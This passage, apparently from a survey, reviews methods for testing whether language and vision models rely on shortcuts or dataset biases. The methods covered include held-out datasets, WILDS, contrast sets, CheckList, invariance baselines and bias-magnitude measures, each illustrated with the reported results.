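Phan and colleagues designed the exam to be the last broad academic test of its kind. Less than two years later, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed it among "legacy evaluations", along with MMLU-Pro and the 2025 AIME. The company, which compares commercial models, now uses a set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond in its main index.

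*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of checking by using questions that almost anyone can answer. Its 544 prompts come in families of four. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues chose each family's starting prompt partly because a leading model's failure on it would be surprising. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed four times out of four within a family. Kelly and colleagues present this drop as a hidden lack of reliability. Multiplication accounts for much of it, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will be right four times in a row only 88.5% of the time.

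## Test items from other sources and in controlled pairs

A test made of one model's failures reflects that model's weaknesses. Researchers can avoid this by choosing test items without using a model. They can take items from a source not used in training, where a shortcut may no longer work. They can also edit existing items slightly, so that a model relying on the shortcut gets some versions wrong.

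### Twelve unseen question-answering datasets

*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest to build reading systems that work on unfamiliar datasets. Ten teams trained their systems on SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and SearchQA, which uses questions from the television quiz *Jeopardy!* The organisers tested the systems on twelve other datasets, including school exams, biomedical abstracts, film plots and lecture transcripts. Teams received some development questions for six of the twelve and did not know what the other six were.

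The winning system, from Baidu, averaged 84.1 F1 on held-out questions from the six training datasets and 72.5 on the twelve unseen datasets. Systems that scored higher on questions from the training datasets generally scored higher on the unseen datasets too. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed only the source of SQuAD's text.

The unseen datasets may be harder or have noisier labels, so the 11.6-point drop doesn't measure reliance on shortcuts. Difficulty varied, since the winner scored 76.1 on the six secret datasets and 68.9 on the six with development questions. To see how much familiarity would help, Fisch and colleagues fine-tuned their BERT system on the development questions for each of those six datasets. Its average rose by 4.6 points to about 62, still 14 points below its score on the original training datasets. The remaining gap could reflect harder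 questions or the small number of new training examples (674 to 2,948 per dataset).

The contest was also poorly suited to detecting whether systems relied on every passage containing an answer. The organisers kept only questions with an answer in the passage so that all 18 datasets would have the same format. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang had criticised this same guarantee in SQuAD 1.1. It failed only when a system read a long passage in pieces, some of which lacked the answer. Apple's team gained up to 1.5 F1 on the unfamiliar datasets by also training on examples without an answer.

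### A baseline for the new source

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets that record each item's source, such as its hospital, region or year. One is the tumour-detection task on which the linear trend between old and new scores broke down. It tests models on slides from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. After ordinary training, a model correctly classified 93.2% of new slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% of slides from the new one. Here too, the new hospital's slides might just be harder to read.

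Koh and colleagues use photographs of wheat fields to explain how to rule this out. The model has to find each head of wheat, and it is trained on photographs from Europe and tested on photographs from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to pick out, so even a model trained on North American fields might do badly there. The fair comparison keeps the test photographs fixed and changes the training data. A model trained without North American photographs scored 49.6%, and one trained with some of them scored 63.3%. Difficulty can't explain the 13.7-point difference, because both models were tested on the same photographs.

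This baseline requires labelled data from the new source, which developers often lack. If people can do the task, developers can use a human score instead, as with the new SQuAD questions from Reddit and Amazon.

The ten datasets don't show how often a change of source lowers performance, because Koh and colleagues kept only those with large drops. They left out several realistic changes that lowered performance only slightly, such as moving a sentiment classifier from some categories of Amazon product to others. They also tried three training methods meant to make models more robust, but these clearly beat ordinary training only on a dataset of toxic comments. On that dataset, ordinary training averaged 92.2% accuracy over all groups but reached only 56.0% on the group with the lowest accuracy. The best method raised that figure to 70.0%.

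Researchers still split data by source. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) presents a similar benchmark for models that combine several kinds of input, and Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test of safety classifiers also splits data this way.

### Measuring reliance on a named shortcut

A good score on an outside dataset doesn't prove that a model uses no shortcuts, because that dataset may reward the same ones. If answers in both datasets tend to appear near words from the question, a model that relies on this pattern will do well on both.

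Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice*, therefore measure reliance on particular shortcuts directly. They start with a pattern, such as the distance between the answer and the nearest question word. A program measures this distance for every question in SQuAD's development set and divides the questions into two groups at a threshold, chosen to make the model's scores on the two groups differ as much as possible. To allow for chance, they score 100 random samples of 800 questions from each group and find the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. The measure of reliance is the gap between the two ranges:

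$$\text{gap} = \max\left(0,\; E^{\text{low}}_{\text{better}} - E^{\text{high}}_{\text{worse}}\right)$$

Here $E^{\text{low}}_{\text{better}}$ is the bottom of the range for the group on which the model does better, and $E^{\text{high}}_{\text{worse}}$ is the top of the range for the other group.

A gap between two groups of questions may only mean that one group is harder for everyone, so the gap was also calculated for SQuAD's human annotators. For word distance, the smaller BERT had a gap of 8.6 points, compared with 0.3 for people, which is good evidence of a shortcut. For answer length, BERT's gap was 12.5 points and people's was 13.6, so long answers are probably just harder to get exactly right.

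Mikula and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on four datasets and tested each version on SQuAD. The gap for word distance was 4.8 after training on SQuAD, 3.6 after Natural Questions and 5.2 after TriviaQA. People wrote the Natural Questions and TriviaQA questions without seeing the passage, so the pattern isn't just a result of how SQuAD's workers wrote theirs. It may be common in ordinary text, or RoBERTa may have learned it before training on any questions. The gap was smallest, at 1.7, after training on adversarially written questions.

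They also tested three methods for reducing BERT's reliance on a pattern. Resampling repeats examples from the rarer group until the two groups are the same size. LearnedMixin trains the model together with a deliberately biased one, so that it learns mainly what the biased one misses. Confidence regularisation makes the model less certain on examples that fit the pattern. They applied each method to six patterns, one at a time, and measured F1 on three outside datasets.

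| Training | Average gap, six patterns | Average gap without answer length | Change in F1 on outside datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.7 | 3.1 | |
| Resampling | 2.9 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| LearnedMixin | 2.3 | 2.6 | −5.3 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 3.3 | +2.3 |
| People | 2.6 | 0.4 | |

Confidence regularisation was the only method that improved scores on the outside data, but it barely changed the gaps. A researcher who judged the methods by those scores would have concluded that it had removed a bias and that the other two had failed. LearnedMixin's results are harder to interpret, because much of its reduction was in the answer-length gap, which people also show. It also lowered scores on SQuAD, so its lower scores on the outside data may reflect general damage to the model.

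The measurement needs only a short program and some duplicate human answers. It also works on models without fine-tuning. T0, a general-purpose model whose training excluded SQuAD, had an average gap of 5.1 over seven patterns, more than twice the human figure of 2.2. But the method can find only shortcuts that someone has already thought of, and a gap can shrink because the model has become worse at the easier questions.

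### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) compares a model's answer to a test item with its answers to copies that an expert has edited slightly, usually in a way that changes the correct answer. In one item, an astronaut followed a normal career progression "once she was picked" by NASA, and the model has to say which event came first. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events but leaves nearly every other word in place. A model that relies on those other words will give the same answer both times and get one of them wrong.

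They made such sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model on each. Consistency is the share of sets in which the model answers the original and every edited copy correctly. The table gives half of the results, using each dataset's usual metric.

| Dataset | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
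| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref (working out who a passage refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| UD English (sentence structure) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The researchers took the test themselves on four datasets, and none of them answered items they had written. They scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals. Their largest drop was on Quoref, where the model dropped 15.1 points, so extra difficulty explains some of the model's drop but probably not most of it.

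Consistency scores aren't comparable between datasets, because sets with more items are harder to get entirely right. IMDb's sets have two items each, for example, while BoolQ's have about six.

Consistency, the share of pairs in which a model gets both versions right, can reveal a fixed habit. In the sentence-structure test, a parser must decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last four words go with "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", the last three go with "demanded". Given the parser's accuracy on each version, its consistency would be about 30% if its errors were independent, and could not be lower than 10.7%. It was 17.3%, which means that when the parser got one version right, it usually got the other wrong. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it favored one attachment for each combination of words and almost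 never changed it to suit the rest of the phrase.

A low score on a contrast set shows that a model has failed to learn something. The experts test only the changes they think of, so a model with a high score may still have gaps. For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items, but parsing items took about 15 minutes each. Gardner and colleagues advise dataset makers to write the edits before release, without looking at a model's answers.

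Recent work still uses contrast sets, though not always under that name. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used harmless rewrites of malicious prompts, which are in effect a contrast set for safety classifiers. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) also scores related prompts as groups.

### CheckList's three kinds of test

Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList method starts with a list of abilities, such as handling negation or the order of events. Testers then try to write three kinds of test for each ability.

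- A minimum functionality test uses many simple examples with known answers, often generated from a template. For example, "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should count as positive or neutral.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant and checks that the prediction stays the same. Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline shouldn't change the tweet's sentiment.
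- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the prediction one way, if it moves at all. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make its sentiment more positive.

The last two kinds don't require labelled examples. In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran all three on commercial systems for judging sentiment. The table gives the percentage of cases each system failed.

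| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality: negation at the end of the sentence | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| Functionality: simple negation ("The food is not poor") | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 |
| Invariance: different place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Invariance: random link or username added | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 |
| Directional: negative phrase added | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 |

A template repeats one construction, so a system that fails every sentence built from it may still read other negations correctly. A BERT model trained on film reviews failed 84.8% of the sentences with a negation at the end, yet it was right on 91.5% of the held-out review sentences that contained some form of negation. The held-out score was accurate for those reviews but didn't show that the model could rarely handle a negation at the end of a sentence.

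They also tested a BERT model that scored 93.2 F1 on SQuAD. It failed 67.5% of cases like the passage "Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is." with the question "Who is a writer?" SQuAD's passages are much longer, so the unusual style may explain some failures, but it can't explain another result from the same template. When the passage stated that a man was not a doctor and a woman was, the model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. With the roles reversed, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. The model was evidently using the gender of the names to choose its answer.

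A Microsoft team that already tested its system extensively spent about five hours with CheckList. It came up with around 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many previously unknown bugs. In a separate study, 18 people each had two hours to test a model. Those given the list of abilities and the template tools wrote an average of 13.5 tests, compared with 5.8 for those given neither. As with contrast sets, passing the tests doesn't prove that a model has the ability they target.

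### Invariance tests need a baseline too

A model whose answer changes when a tweet mentions Canada instead of Cuba may be sensitive to place names or to any change in the text. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of sensitivity in *Compared to What?* with 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answer of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 14.9% of the time. Rewording one sentence without altering its meaning changed the answer 14.1% of the time, so the 14.9% is not evidence that the model is particularly sensitive to gender.

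Yang and colleagues recommend comparing every targeted edit with a harmless rewording of about the same size. When they applied this to an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. With a 5% threshold and no correction for multiple tests, chance alone would produce about six. They still found clear gender bias with this comparison when models predicted people's occupations from their biographies, so it doesn't remove every effect.

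In CheckList's tests, adding a random link or username changed the prediction of Amazon's system more often than changing a place name did. Google's system changed its prediction in 20.8% of tests that changed a place name, but also in 16.2% of tests that replaced one neutral word with another. Much of the apparent sensitivity to place names may therefore be a general tendency to change predictions after small edits.

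Invariance tests are common in current work on language models. *perturber* (2026) provides 68 standard edits for use across studies, and cites a study by Romanou and colleagues in which a single edit reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) adds one word to questions from GSM8K, MMLU and an easier science test. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that most models give different answers to different wordings of the same question. Average accuracy can hide these changes in answers. In *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), neutral changes to statistics questions from MMLU had almost no consistent effect on the accuracy of 26 models, because gains and losses roughly cancelled.

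These tests measure stability, and a stable model can still rely on shortcuts. For example, a model that picks the right option by its style, without using the question, will pass any test that only rewords the question.

### Training on the biased part of a dataset

In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) make a harder test from a dataset's existing items. They divide the dataset into biased items, which fit its common patterns, and anti-biased items, which go against them. They then train a model only on the biased items and test it only on the anti-biased ones.

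They find the anti-biased items in three ways. One chooses items that a model keeps getting wrong during training, and another chooses items that are hard to label from part of the input. The third groups items that a model represents similarly and picks those whose label is in the minority in their group. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI with this last method, except for the 88.4, which is an average over all three.

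| Training data | Ordinary test | Anti-biased items | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of MNLI | 90.4 | 71.9 | 56.5 |
| Random 79% | 90.3 | 71.9 | 55.7 |
| Biased 79% | 88.4 | 50.5 | 2.9 |

Training on the biased items lowered scores by only 2 points on the ordinary test, but by 21 on the anti-biased items and more than 50 on HANS's non-entailed pairs. Selecting items that are difficult for a model also brings in mislabeled ones, as it does in adversarial tests. Wrong labels can't explain these drops, though, because all three models answered the same test items.

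The test is very demanding. Applied to the invented date questions, it would leave only training examples in which the first date in the passage is correct, so a model would have no reason to learn to read the question. A low score therefore shows how a model learns from heavily biased data, not how much a model trained on the full dataset relies on the bias. When Reif and Schwartz returned a fifth of the anti-biased items to the training set, the model recovered about half of the accuracy it had lost. A standard debiasing method raised accuracy on MNLI's anti-biased items only from 50.5% to 50.7%.

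The procedure is automatic and needs no new items, but only 13% to 21% of the original test items are anti-biased, so a small test set yields too few of them. The procedure also requires a training set, which most benchmarks for general-purpose models lack.

### How strong biases are in real data

Purpose-built datasets may exaggerate the problem they are meant to study. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, measure bias in two ways:

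$$\rho_a = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(y),\, P(y \mid a)\big), \qquad \text{prevalence} = \sum_{a:\, \rho_a > \theta} P(a)$$

The magnitude $\rho_a$ measures how much the mix of labels $y$ changes among items with feature $a$, and is zero if the mix doesn't change. Prevalence is the share of items that have a feature whose magnitude exceeds a threshold $\theta$. In SNLI, for example, the word "nobody" has a high magnitude because it always marks a contradiction, but it adds little to prevalence because it is rare.

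At a threshold of 0.1, prevalence was 100% in the purpose-built datasets. It was 8% for the link between gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of internet photographs, and 15% for the link between race and predicted risk in COMPAS, a set of scores meant to predict reoffending.

This matters for methods developed on the purpose-built data. One method, LfF, trains a deliberately biased model and gives extra weight to the examples on which that model performs poorly. Kuang and colleagues tested it on images of digits whose colour partly predicted the answer. LfF raised accuracy on images that went against the bias from 48.5% to 65.6% when the bias was strong and widespread, but lowered it from 91.1% to 68.4% when the bias was weak and rare. In the second case, most images had no misleading colour, so the biased model learned to recognise the digits in them, and LfF gave those useful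 images too little weight.

But the prevalence figures for COCO and COMPAS each cover a single attribute, and a dataset can contain many weak biases that add up, as SNLI does.
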